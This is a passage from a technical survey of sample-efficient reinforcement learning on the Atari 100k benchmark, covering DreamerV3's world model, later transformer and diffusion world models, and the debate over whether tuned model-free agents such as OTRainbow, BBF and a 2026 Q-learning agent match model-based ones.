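- The sequence model computes h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) from the previous state and action.
- The encoder looks at the new screen x_t and draws z_t from a distribution q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
- The dynamics predictor guesses z_t without seeing the screen, by drawing from p(z_t | h_t).

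The deterministic part serves as memory and can store, for example, the ball's direction in Pong. The random part represents what the past does not determine. If the ball is equally likely to go up or down after a point, a model that always gave one answer would have to pick one direction or predict a blur between them. The dynamics predictor can give each direction a probability of one half and draw one. From DreamerV2 onwards, z_t is a list of variables that each take one of a fixed set of values. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), these replaced the continuous, normally distributed variables of the first version.

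Other networks use both h_t and z_t to predict the reward r_t, a flag c_t that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and the screen. The screen predictions are needed only to train the model. Imagined rollouts have no screen to encode, so the dynamics predictor supplies z_t, and Dreamer can continue the rollout without generating screens.

### The training loss

All parts of the world model train together on sequences from the replay buffer. For each step the loss is

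L = 1 · L_pred + 1 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z_t | h_t, x_t)) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ sg(p(z_t | h_t)) ])

The prediction loss L_pred is low when the state contains enough information to reconstruct the screen and predict the reward and the flag. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The operator sg, as in EfficientZero, treats the term inside it as a constant during training. L_dyn therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder's output. L_rep trains the encoder to match the predictor's output, which makes states easier to predict, but it has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn.

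Suppose z_t consists of one variable, the ball's direction, and the ball is going up, so the encoder gives "up" a probability near 1. If the predictor gives "up" a probability of 0.1, the divergence is about ln(1 / 0.1), or 2.3, and training raises that probability. If the predictor gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.69, which is below the floor of 1, so neither loss has any effect. Without the floor, the networks could make z_t perfectly predictable by leaving all information out of it.

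Rewards vary widely in size between games. Dreamer compresses large numbers with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9 but hardly changes numbers close to zero. The networks that predict rewards and returns assign probabilities to a set of values evenly spaced on this scale, so a game with scores in the thousands can use the same settings as Pong.

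MuZero learns its states from rewards, values and policies alone, but Dreamer learns them mostly by reconstructing the screen images. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by stopping either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the states. Performance fell far more without the reconstruction signal. EfficientZero likewise performed worse when Ye and colleagues removed its consistency loss. But because reconstruction rewards accuracy over the whole image, the model can neglect small details that matter, such as the ball in Pong.

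### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Dreamer has a policy network, the actor, and a value network, the critic. One round of training works as follows:

1. Dreamer takes sequences from the replay buffer and encodes them. Each resulting state is a starting point for a rollout.
2. The actor draws an action, the sequence model and the dynamics predictor produce the next state, and the model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. This repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps.
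3. Dreamer works backwards through the rollout to estimate the return at each step.
4. The critic learns to predict these returns. It also trains, with a lower weight, on the real rewards in the buffer.
5. The actor learns to favour actions that led to higher returns than the critic expected.

Writing r_t for the predicted reward after the action at step t, and v_{t+1} for the critic's value of the state that follows, the return in step 3 is

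R_t = r_t + γc_t · [(1 − λ)v_{t+1} + λR_{t+1}]

At the end of the rollout, R is the critic's value for the final state. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic's value for the next state. In a made-up rollout with λ = 0.9 and no discounting, three actions bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the critic values the states after them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The return at the third action is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. At the second it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.04, and at the first it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.04 = 0.96. If the critic valued the starting state at 0.3, the first action turned out 0.66 better than expected, so training makes that action more likely.

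The actor's objective is to increase

Σ_t [ (R_t − v_t) / max(1, S) · ln π(a_t | s_t) + ηH ]

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of the chosen action, and S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by S puts high-scoring games on a common scale. Dreamer never divides by less than 1, so it does not magnify noise when rewards are close to zero. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is, and η is 0.0003.

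This small bonus for randomness is the actor's only incentive to explore. A world model would allow a more directed method called optimistic exploration, in which the agent assumes that situations its model is unsure about are rewarding, tries them, and either finds a reward or improves the model. Dreamer does not do this. DreamerV3 scores zero on Freeway, a road-crossing game in Atari 100k.

### Practice compared with search

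Dreamer runs its actor only once before each action. This speed makes it suitable for physical robots, and DayDreamer tested it on them. Unlike the original EfficientZero, it can also control machines with many motors. But it can't make up for a weak policy by looking ahead, so mistakes that a search would catch persist until training removes them.

Model errors also affect the two designs differently. In a search, an error affects one decision, and the next search starts from a real screen. In Dreamer, an error that makes a bad action look good trains the actor to take that action everywhere the error occurs. Short rollouts limit the damage, as they do for SimPLe. New experience also helps, because once the actor starts to exploit an error, its real steps end up in the buffer and the model can learn from them.

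### DreamerV3's results

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight groups of tasks, including Atari, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, and trained each agent on a single A100 GPU. It matched or beat specialised agents in every group except Atari 100k, where EfficientZero scored higher. On the full Atari benchmark, with 200 million frames per game, it beat MuZero using a fraction of the computation. In the DMLab mazes, it did better after 100 million steps than the model-free agents IMPALA and R2D2+ did after a billion. The ratio of sample counts, which is the measure Dorner prefers, is therefore at least ten. However, those two agents were built for scale and not for learning from little data.

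Using the same settings for every task improves sample efficiency in a way that benchmarks don't measure. Tuning an agent for a new task means training it many times, and its step count leaves out those runs. DreamerV3's settings were not quite fixed, since Hafner and colleagues chose the replay ratio to suit each benchmark's step budget. On Atari 100k, later researchers who reproduced the agent used a setting that replays each real step 256 times on average.

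Hafner and colleagues rank EfficientZero first on Atari 100k but say that a fair comparison is difficult, partly because EfficientZero resets levels early to get more varied data. They rank DreamerV3 above the other agents they considered, including SPR and SimPLe. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists DreamerV3's published score for each game, and these scores give a normalised mean of 1.25 and a median of 0.49. Wang and colleagues used the same median but a lower mean when they compared DreamerV3 with EfficientZero V2. DreamerV3 scores above the human reference on only seven of the 26 games, and Boxing, Krull and Up N Down account for more than half of the total used to calculate its mean.

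### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known result is on Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player must obtain 12 items in order, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 started from an untrained network and used no human recordings or sequence of easier lessons. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, in nine days on one GPU. Several other agents got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

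Hafner and colleagues describe 100 million steps as about 100 days of play, but their figure of 30 minutes per 36,000-step episode implies 58 days. That is roughly 4,000 times as long as the experienced player needs, not counting the hours the player had already spent on Minecraft. DreamerV3 also finds a diamond only occasionally, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025).

The experimenters made the game somewhat easier. The agent could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than usual because a policy that draws its actions at random would hardly ever hold a button down for hundreds of steps. The intermediate rewards also matter. An imagined rollout of 16 steps covers 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, so the actor learns about later rewards only through the critic's estimates. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for 5% as much as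 an immediate one, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. The agent therefore learns a chain of shorter tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about learning a long task from a single reward at the end.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learns from recorded play. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, describes Dreamer 4's world model as a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which works on a grid of continuous values for each image. The model generates those values by removing noise in steps of adjustable size, which makes it fast enough to run in real time.

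If a sample is a step that the agent itself takes in the environment, training on recordings uses none. This count leaves out the recorded steps, which were real interactions by a player, and the learning that made the player good enough to be worth recording. Dreamer 4's zero is therefore not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 100 million, because it measures how much new interaction an agent needs once others have played, rather than how much it needs to learn on its own.

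### Transformer and diffusion models

Other researchers kept Dreamer's training in imagination but replaced its recurrent model. IRIS turns each screen into several discrete tokens and has a transformer predict the next ones, as a language model predicts words. This preserves visual detail, but the model must run several times per imagined screen. STORM also uses a transformer, but it uses a single token per screen and is much faster. DIAMOND predicts the pixels themselves with a diffusion model, which starts from a noisy image and cleans it up step by step. According to Kim, diffusion models are good at visual detail but poor at long-term dependencies.

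Lu and colleagues retrained five such agents on the same type of graphics card, an RTX 3090, which makes their computing times comparable:

| Agent | World model | Hours per game | Published score on Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent network | 4–4.5 | −4.0 |
| STORM | Transformer | 5–5.5 | 11.0 |
| TWISTER | Transformer | 10–11 | 20.0 |
| Simulus | Discrete tokens | 23–25 | 19.9 |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion | 145–150 | 20.4 |

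The newer models do much better on Pong, where the score depends on a small ball, but the change over all 26 games is less clear. STORM's published scores give a mean of 1.27 and a median of 0.58, against DreamerV3's 1.25 and 0.49. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran STORM with its official code in *Mixture-of-World Models* and got a mean of 1.142. Lu and colleagues' single run of STORM gives a mean of 1.03. Both reruns fall below STORM's published mean by far more than the 0.02 that separates that mean from DreamerV3's.

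### One model for 26 games

All these agents learn each game from scratch. Zhang and colleagues trained a single agent on all 26, with 100,000 steps from each. Their Mixture-of-World Models has several image encoders, each shared by games that pull the network's weights in similar directions during a warm-up phase. It also has one transformer that all games use and a set of expert transformers, of which each game uses a few. A version of STORM that merely received a label for each game failed to learn properly, even with several image encoders, and tended to mix up the games in its imagined screens.

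The single agent reached a mean normalised score of 1.104, close to the 1.142 of the 26 separate STORM agents in the rerun, with about half their combined file size. It used the same number of samples per game, however, so these averages give no evidence that training on the other 25 games reduced the experience needed for each one.

Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain in sample efficiency on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their agent, which learned from images, succeeded in 74.5% of attempts after 15 million steps. The model-free agent MOORE, which had direct access to object positions, reached 72.9% after 100 million steps. But their agent had 500 steps for each attempt and MOORE had 150, so the success rates are hard to compare.

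### Does a larger model need less data?

Hafner and colleagues tested versions of DreamerV3 with 12 million to 400 million parameters on one DMLab task and on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. They found that larger versions scored higher and needed fewer real steps. Kim studied the effect of model size on all 26 Atari games, holding the data fixed.

Kim first trained an expert policy on each game with PPO, a common model-free method, using up to about 100 million steps. Kim then recorded 100,000 steps of the expert's play. At step i, the expert acted at random with probability 1 − log₁₀(1 + i)/5, which is 0.4 after 1,000 steps and 0.2 after 10,000, so about 9% of the recorded actions were random. The data therefore included both examples of play going wrong and stages that a beginner never reaches. Kim then trained transformers of 2 to 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million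 parameters, to predict each game, and measured their errors on data held back from training.

Prediction error fell steadily with model size on 12 games. On six others, such as Freeway, where cars move at constant speed, increasing size beyond a small model made no difference. On another six, including Alien and Breakout, large models did worse because they memorised the recordings. On Pong and Q*bert, errors fell up to a moderate size, rose, and then fell again in the largest models. So the pattern Hafner and colleagues report is common but not universal, at least for prediction error on a fixed set of data.

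A single transformer trained on all 26 games, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, scaled more consistently. Once it was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger never made its predictions worse on any game. This could be simply because it had 26 times as much data, so Kim also ran a small test with the total fixed at 100,000 steps. With data from Amidar alone, errors on Amidar began to rise beyond 12 layers, but when half the data came from Assault, they kept falling up to 48 layers. Variety therefore seems to protect against memorising, though Kim tested only two pairs of games and the effect was weaker in the second. At the same size, specialised models still predicted their own games better than the joint model did.

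Finally, Kim trained new policies from scratch inside the best single-game models, with no further real play. These policies reached a median score of 0.770, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and the expert scores 1. This figure is not comparable with the human-normalised scores of Atari 100k, because the budget of 100,000 steps excludes the expert's training, which was up to a thousand times as long, and because every model used the same image encoder, which was trained on all 26 games.

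### Testing the model without its agent

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that had gathered their own data. They trained the five agents in the table above with 100,000 steps, froze each final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it using the agent's own training method. If the model is a good simulator, the new policy should play about as well as the original agent. The table gives scores on Pong, where −21 is the minimum, and medians over 26 games, calculated from their per-game results. They left DIAMOND out of the larger test because it would have taken about 17 days per game.

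| Agent | Pong: agent | Pong: new policy | Median: agent | Median: new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | – | – |

For every model, the new policy did worse than the agent on at least 22 of the 26 games. Each result comes from one training run, and the reproduced DreamerV3 was weaker than the published one except on Pong, but differences this large on so many games are not noise.

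The models differ more than a count of games shows. Simulus's new policies kept about three quarters of its mean score and reached 138 on Breakout, more than four times the human reference. A model in which a policy can learn Breakout to that level from scratch has captured a good deal of the game. STORM's new policies did worse than a random player on 21 games and scored exactly zero in every episode on 13. A policy that always repeats one useless action would produce such scores, which suggests that training collapsed inside the model. That is a serious fault in a simulator, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the model's ordinary predictions are.

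Lu and colleagues also let an outside policy, trained in the real game, play Pong inside each model. Balls vanished or changed direction for no reason, and paddles disappeared or failed to respond. The imagined games looked consistent when the agents' own policies played. The models had evidently learned the kind of play their own agents produced and were unreliable on other kinds of play.

Giving the ball more weight in the reconstruction loss helped four of the five models. In a version of the test where every policy learned from imagined images, DIAMOND's score rose from −9.6 to −1.0 and DreamerV3's from −19.2 to −13.4. These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Lu and colleagues chose each model's extra weight using scores from the same test. With either of the other two weights they tried, DreamerV3 scored the minimum of −21.

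### Strong agents with inaccurate models

An agent can evidently play well without an accurate model of the game. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model only needs to be accurate close to the agent's current play, because new real experience keeps correcting it. To test this, they trained agents on Pong for 50% longer than usual and stopped updating the world model at various points, while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 finished with a score of 1.0 when updates continued throughout and −21 when they stopped after the usual 100,000 steps. It had played far better than −21 before the updates stopped, so practice in an uncorrected model destroyed a policy that already worked. DIAMOND and TWISTER also got worse, but Simulus did not, and STORM did badly only when the updates stopped early. Constant correction therefore helps explain the performance of only some agents.

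Kim's result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that 100,000 steps are too few to learn a usable simulator. New policies trained inside his frozen models played at about three quarters of the expert's level. Several differences could explain this. One is that Kim used a separate reward predictor, selected because it rarely predicted rewards that were not there, which gave the policy less to exploit. The data probably matters too, because an expert's recordings cover late stages and recoveries from mistakes, while an agent that starts from nothing uses many of its steps on poor play. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Simulus's model on other agents' recordings of Pong. The new policy scored −16.8 with DIAMOND's recordings and 1.0 with STORM's.

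A low sample count on Atari 100k is thus evidence that an agent can learn one task quickly while it keeps playing, but not that it understands the game well enough to learn a different way of playing without more experience. The accurate models in Kim's study could support that kind of learning, but they depended on experts trained for up to 100 million steps.

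## SimPLe, tuned Rainbow and BBF: whether a learned model is needed

EfficientZero and Dreamer both use a learned model and learn Atari games from little data, but the model may not be the reason. A model-free agent might do as well with the same number of training updates. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, when SimPLe's developers presented it as needing far less data than model-free methods. Within a year, other researchers had matched SimPLe by changing a few settings of Rainbow, an older model-free agent.

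### SimPLe's claim and its baseline

Kaiser and colleagues counted how many steps other agents needed to reach the score SimPLe had after 100,000 steps. Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, needed more than twice as many on over half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. PPO, another model-free method, needed even more, with some games taking about 10 million steps.

SimPLe's learned model takes about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame, whereas the Atari emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds. The learned game is therefore about 80 times slower than the real one, so training in it makes sense only if real steps are scarce.

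The Rainbow baseline was the weak point of the comparison, because Kaiser and colleagues tuned it to score well after a million steps and then compared it with SimPLe at 100,000. Rainbow's original settings call for one update every four steps, or at most 25,000 updates in 100,000 steps, while SimPLe's policy trained on at least 125 imagined steps for every real one. The two agents therefore differed both in whether they had a model and in how much they trained on each piece of experience.

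### Rainbow with more updates

The first reply, DeepMind's *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019), changed three of Rainbow's settings. The resulting agent, which later papers call data-efficient Rainbow (DER), updates after every step, starts training after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and adds up 20 real rewards in its value targets instead of three, so that each update carries reward information further back. DER matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It drew 3.2 million steps from its replay buffer, while SimPLe used 15.2 million steps generated by its model.

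In *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, Kielak (2020) went further and made eight updates per step, 32 times the usual number. This agent, OTRainbow ("overtrained Rainbow"), trained within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took over three weeks. Each agent outscored the other on 13 of the 26 games. On Freeway, where Kaiser and colleagues had reported their largest saving, OTRainbow scored 25.0 and SimPLe 16.7.

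Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged both results in the final version of their paper. They had improved SimPLe since the preprint that van Hasselt and colleagues used, and they also count 13 wins each for the improved SimPLe and DER.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, as usually quoted | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| SimPLe, main version only | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| OTRainbow | 0.264 | 0.204 |

The usual figures for SimPLe overstate its performance. They match the result of taking, on each game, the better score from two versions of SimPLe, one of which trained its world model five times as long as the other. The longer-trained version, which Kaiser and colleagues present as SimPLe, has a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.13 on the same scale. Most of the difference between this mean and the usual one comes from Krull, where the longer-trained version scored 2,205 and the other 4,540. The longer-trained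 version's remaining lead over OTRainbow comes almost entirely from Crazy Climber. Over the other 25 games, both agents have a mean of 0.26.

Kielak also ran Rainbow with its standard settings for longer, so the ratio of sample counts can be estimated. Its median score, using an older set of human scores, was almost zero after 100,000 steps, 0.15 after a million and 0.75 after two million. OTRainbow reached 0.20 after 100,000 steps. Retuning therefore made Rainbow between 10 and 20 times as sample-efficient at that score. A trend line through published results would show this gain as progress even though the algorithm had hardly changed.

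Kielak concludes that SimPLe's advantage came from extra updates and not from its model, but the experiment shows only that extra updates are enough to reach SimPLe's level. SimPLe may have got there another way. The two agents are good at different games, with SimPLe scoring almost three times as much on Crazy Climber and OTRainbow more than twice as much on Hero. Running SimPLe with fewer updates would have been a more direct test. Some earlier evidence does support Kielak. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling gave a version of DQN extra updates in 2018, and Kielak reports that their agent with a learned model did no better than that.

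### The replay buffer as a model

Van Hasselt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this result. A replay buffer stores steps that really happened, so its information about them is always correct. If an agent uses a model only to predict the outcomes of those stored steps, the model can at best match the buffer, and any error makes it worse.

The equivalence is exact in one simple case, when the value function is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the situation. Fitting a linear model to the data and solving it then gives the same values as least-squares temporal-difference learning, a standard model-free method. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that this does not extend straightforwardly to neural networks or to choosing actions.

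They defined planning as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. By this definition, DQN plans whenever it trains on old experience. In a small maze, they compared an agent using replay to one using a learned model. Both agents needed fewer real steps when they made more updates per step, and they improved at similar rates.

However, a buffer covers only actions the agent has taken, and it rarely contains the agent's exact current situation. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expect a learned model to help in two ways.

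One use of a learned model is to plan forward from the current situation to choose the next action. Model errors do limited damage here. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it and gets the data it needs to correct the model. In a maze of four rooms, searching further ahead reduced the number of steps the agent needed.

The other is to plan backward. The model takes a real situation and predicts which earlier situation and action could have led to it, and the agent updates the value of that earlier situation. If the prediction is wrong, the update probably affects a situation that will never occur, whereas a wrong forward prediction corrupts the value of a real situation. In the maze, backward planning learned faster than forward planning, but without random moves it was about as good as replay early on and slightly worse later.

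This argument applies only partly to SimPLe. Its rollouts start from stored states but continue for 50 steps with actions chosen by a new policy, so most of the transitions its model predicts are not in the replay buffer. The argument helps explain why SimPLe's advantage was small, but doesn't rule out an advantage. The evidence from later agents is mixed. MuZero and EfficientZero plan forward to choose actions, as van Hasselt and colleagues recommend. But Dreamer works well on a wide range of tasks even though it trains its policy on forward rollouts, which van Hasselt and colleagues expected to be less effective.

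### Formal results on each side

Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that a learned model can make training diverge in a setting where replay is stable. The agent estimates the value of a fixed policy with a linear function. It uses temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of each situation towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Training is stable if the agent draws steps uniformly from a buffer of complete episodes. If it draws only the situations from the buffer and uses a learned model to predict what happens next, the weights can grow without limit.

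Their example has two situations, numbered 1 and 2, and no rewards. The estimated value of situation s is w·s, so the correct weight w is zero. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that either situation leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability. The discounted value of the next situation is then 0.99 × 1.5w on average, or 1.485w. An update at situation 1 raises its value from w towards 1.485w, which increases w. An update at situation 2 lowers its value from 2w towards 1.485w, which reduces w. If d is the share of updates made at situation 1, the average change in w is proportional to

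d · (1.485 − 1)w + (1 − d) · 2 · (1.485 − 2)w = [0.485d − 1.03(1 − d)]w

At d = 0.5, the actual frequency of situation 1, this is −0.27w and the weight shrinks towards zero. At d = 0.9, it is +0.33w and the weight keeps growing. The change from shrinking to growing occurs at about d = 0.68.

A buffer of complete episodes avoids the problem because the share of updates at each situation matches how often the stored steps lead there. A model's predictions may lead to situations in different proportions from those in the buffer. This mismatch can cause divergence even with a perfectly accurate model, because the agent may still sample situations in the wrong proportions.

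The assumptions are too restrictive for the guarantee to cover Rainbow, the agent compared with SimPLe, because Rainbow uses a neural network, keeps changing its policy, and replays some steps more often than others. SimPLe also trained without diverging. The proof identifies a real risk of learned models, but we can't use it to predict which agent will do better on Atari.

On the other side, *The Benefits Of Model-based Generalization In Reinforcement Learning* proves that learning a model first can narrow down the possible value functions more than learning values directly from the same data. This benefit isn't obvious, because value functions generalise to new situations just as models do.

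For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of 100 cells, with a reward at the far end, has data from only the first ten cells and the last ten. If it learns a model and assumes that moving right has the same effect everywhere, its data determine what would happen in the middle, so it can calculate the value of cell 50. If it learns values directly, its data only relate the values of neighbouring cells it has visited, so many values for cell 50 remain possible.

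This advantage depends on whether the environment follows a rule simpler than its value function, and whether the agent considers the right kind of rule. Atari games have such rules. For example, the ball in Pong moves in much the same way all over the screen. But the models that Lu and colleagues froze and tested often hadn't learned these rules well enough to support a new way of playing.

### SPR and BBF

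Later model-free agents used one part of the model-based approach. SPR builds on Rainbow and learns to predict its own later hidden states, with the kind of loss EfficientZero adopted. This helps it learn which features of the screen matter, but it doesn't search with the predictions or train on imagined rollouts. Its median score of 0.415 is about twice OTRainbow's.

BBF (*Bigger, Better, Faster*), from 2023, keeps SPR's predictive loss and reuses data much more heavily. It makes eight updates per step, like OTRainbow, but with a much larger network. A network trained this hard on its first few thousand steps can overfit to them and then adapt slowly to later ones, a problem called primacy bias. BBF therefore resets part of its network to random values at regular intervals. It keeps the replay buffer after each reset, so the network can relearn from everything the agent has seen, which takes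 more computation but no extra samples.

BBF also changes its value targets after each reset. At first they include ten real rewards before the value estimate, later only three. A freshly reset network gives poor value estimates, so it makes sense to rely on real rewards until the estimates improve. Meanwhile the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts 5% as much as an immediate one at the start and 74% as much at the end, so the network learns about the near future first.

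BBF's mean of 2.247 is higher than EfficientZero's, but its median of 0.917 is lower. Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull account for more than half of the summed scores used to calculate BBF's mean. BBF trains with about 800,000 ordinary network updates. EfficientZero makes fewer but larger updates, and also has to run searches to compute their targets.

### A recent agent with no predictive model

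BBF leaves some doubt about whether a learned model is needed, because its predictive loss is a learned model of a kind. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has no such loss and predicts only returns. The agent has 16 networks, each of which estimates 51 points of the distribution of returns for every action. It chooses actions by the average of these estimates and makes four updates per step.

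Chen and colleagues designed the agent to address a fault they found in Q-learning. When an action earns a reward, training raises its value in the situation where the agent took it, and also in the next situation, because the network represents the two similarly. The next value target uses the action with the highest value, which is now probably the same action, so its value rises further. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this loop could push the value up to 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. The agent breaks the loop by excluding the rewarded action when it calculates the next value. It also resets any layer whose largest weight exceeds six times the 99th percentile.

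| Agent | Use of a learned model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTRainbow | None | 0.264 | 0.204 |
| BBF | Extra training signal | 2.247 | 0.917 |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 1.799 | 1.045 |
| EfficientZero | Search and extra training signal | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Search and extra training signal | 2.428 | 1.286 |

The agent's median is above the human reference, and it beats the human on 14 games, as many as EfficientZero. The paper compares the agent with 11 others, including BBF, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, but not with either version of EfficientZero, so the claim that it has the highest median holds only among the agents listed.

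Chen and colleagues tested individual components only on Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout. Adding networks generally helped. Excluding the rewarded action and resetting layers each gave a clear gain only on Alien, so the ideas they emphasise most may not explain most of the result. More updates per step did not always help. Among settings of one, two, four and eight, Alien and Amidar did well with four, Bank Heist kept improving up to eight, and Breakout did best with few. Any fixed setting is a compromise between games, and choosing it on the same 26 games used for the final score gives an agent some advantage.

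### Differences in test settings

The scores in the table come from experiments with different rules. Chen and colleagues end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life. The value target for that step then includes only the immediate reward, so the agent quickly learns that losing a life is bad. An agent that plays on has to work this out from lower scores later. The signal comes from the game's life counter and takes no extra samples, so the step count doesn't reflect it. Hafner and colleagues object to a similar practice in EfficientZero, which they say resets levels early to get more varied data. The agent still takes 100,000 steps but may learn more from them. It isn't clear how much either practice helps, because the published comparisons don't rerun all the agents under common rules.

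The results also depend on which human scores are used for comparison. SimPLe's score of 7.8 on Boxing is 188% of the human score in Kielak's table, 4.3, but only 64% of the one Chen and colleagues use, 12.1. The human scores in Kielak's table lower SimPLe's median, however, to 0.10.

The number of runs per game also varies. Kaiser and colleagues and van Hasselt and colleagues used five, Ye and colleagues used three, and Chen and colleagues say only that they averaged several. The median score of Chen and colleagues' agent is 14% higher than BBF's, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On the more stable interquartile mean, their agent and BBF are almost level, at 1.070 and 1.045. These two agents and the original EfficientZero cannot be ranked reliably. EfficientZero V2's lead is larger but also uncertain.

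### Whether rankings hold across data budgets

Kaiser and colleagues chose Rainbow as a baseline because it was among the best agents with plentiful data. But an agent that is the best after 200 million frames may not be the best after 400,000, so beating it at 400,000 frames shows little. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that much of the literature on Atari 100k makes the same mistake.

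Korkmaz supports this with a theorem about agents whose value function is linear in d features. It measures regret, the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. An earlier result by Zanette and colleagues shows that the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee grows roughly as

d√K + √d · I · K

where I measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning d weights. The second is the cost of errors that no amount of data can remove. More features make the first term larger but can make the second much smaller.

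Take an invented small model with 10 features and a large one with 40, and let √d · I be 0.1 for the small model and 0.01 for the large one:

| Episodes | Small model: 10√K + 0.1K | Large model: 40√K + 0.01K |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 |

The small model has the lower regret up to about 111,000 episodes, and the large one after that.

The theorem shows only that a reversal is possible, and Korkmaz claims more than that. It compares what algorithms can guarantee in the worst case, and the worst cases for the small and large models are different environments, so it doesn't show two agents switching rank on the same game. An example of a reversal also doesn't establish how often reversals happen, so the theorem doesn't justify the conclusion that performance with much data carries no relevant information about performance with little. BBF's large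 network is a practical counterexample to the simple reading that small models are better when data is scarce.

Korkmaz's experiments, which compare seven relatives of DQN on Atari 100k, are more informative. One agent has a dueling network, which separately estimates how good a situation is and how much better each action is than the others. Three more, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn the whole distribution of returns, an approach that produced the best results when data was plentiful. After 100,000 steps, the dueling agent had a median score of 0.230, compared with 0.094 for C51, 0.082 for QRDQN and 0.053 for IQN.

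This reversal is less clear than it looks. C51's mean score is slightly higher than the dueling agent's, at 0.311 against 0.292. Korkmaz also gave every agent the settings of DrQ, a model-free agent that trains on randomly altered copies of each screen. These settings probably suit the dueling agent best, because DrQ also has a dueling network. Rainbow combines a dueling network with C51's way of learning distributions, and it reached a median of 0.204 once Kielak had tuned it for little data. An agent that learns distributions can therefore reach a much higher median than 0.094.

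The DrQ paper reported a median score 82% higher than DER's but did not compare DrQ with the plain dueling agent it builds on. According to Korkmaz, DrQ's advantage over that agent is only 11%, and the dueling agent is 15% better than DrQ in the rerun by Agarwal and colleagues. Both differences could be noise, and Chen and colleagues list a median of 0.313 for DrQ, which would put it 36% ahead of the dueling agent. The size of DrQ's improvement is therefore uncertain, but the missing comparison made it look larger than it probably was.

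SimPLe's ranking against PPO also depends on the data budget. SimPLe was far ahead at 100,000 steps, but its advantage had disappeared by 500,000. Kaiser and colleagues also started ordinary PPO training from SimPLe's policy. This improved performance at first but lowered it in the end, probably because the policy had become too predictable to keep exploring. A learned model can therefore save samples early in training without producing a better final agent.

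### How much of the saving comes from the model

DQN had a median score of 0.959 after 50 million steps per game. Chen and colleagues' agent passed this after 100,000 steps, without a model of the environment. By this measure, model-free methods have reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of at least 500. The comparison is less favourable by the mean, since DQN's 2.20 is still above that agent's 1.80 and about level with BBF's 2.25.

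EfficientZero V2's median is 23% higher than the best model-free median in the table, and its mean is 8% higher than the best model-free mean. These gaps are the most direct evidence on Atari 100k that a learned model improves scores beyond what more updates, larger networks and better value estimates achieve. The gaps can't be converted into a ratio of sample counts without learning curves, and differences in test settings may explain part of them.

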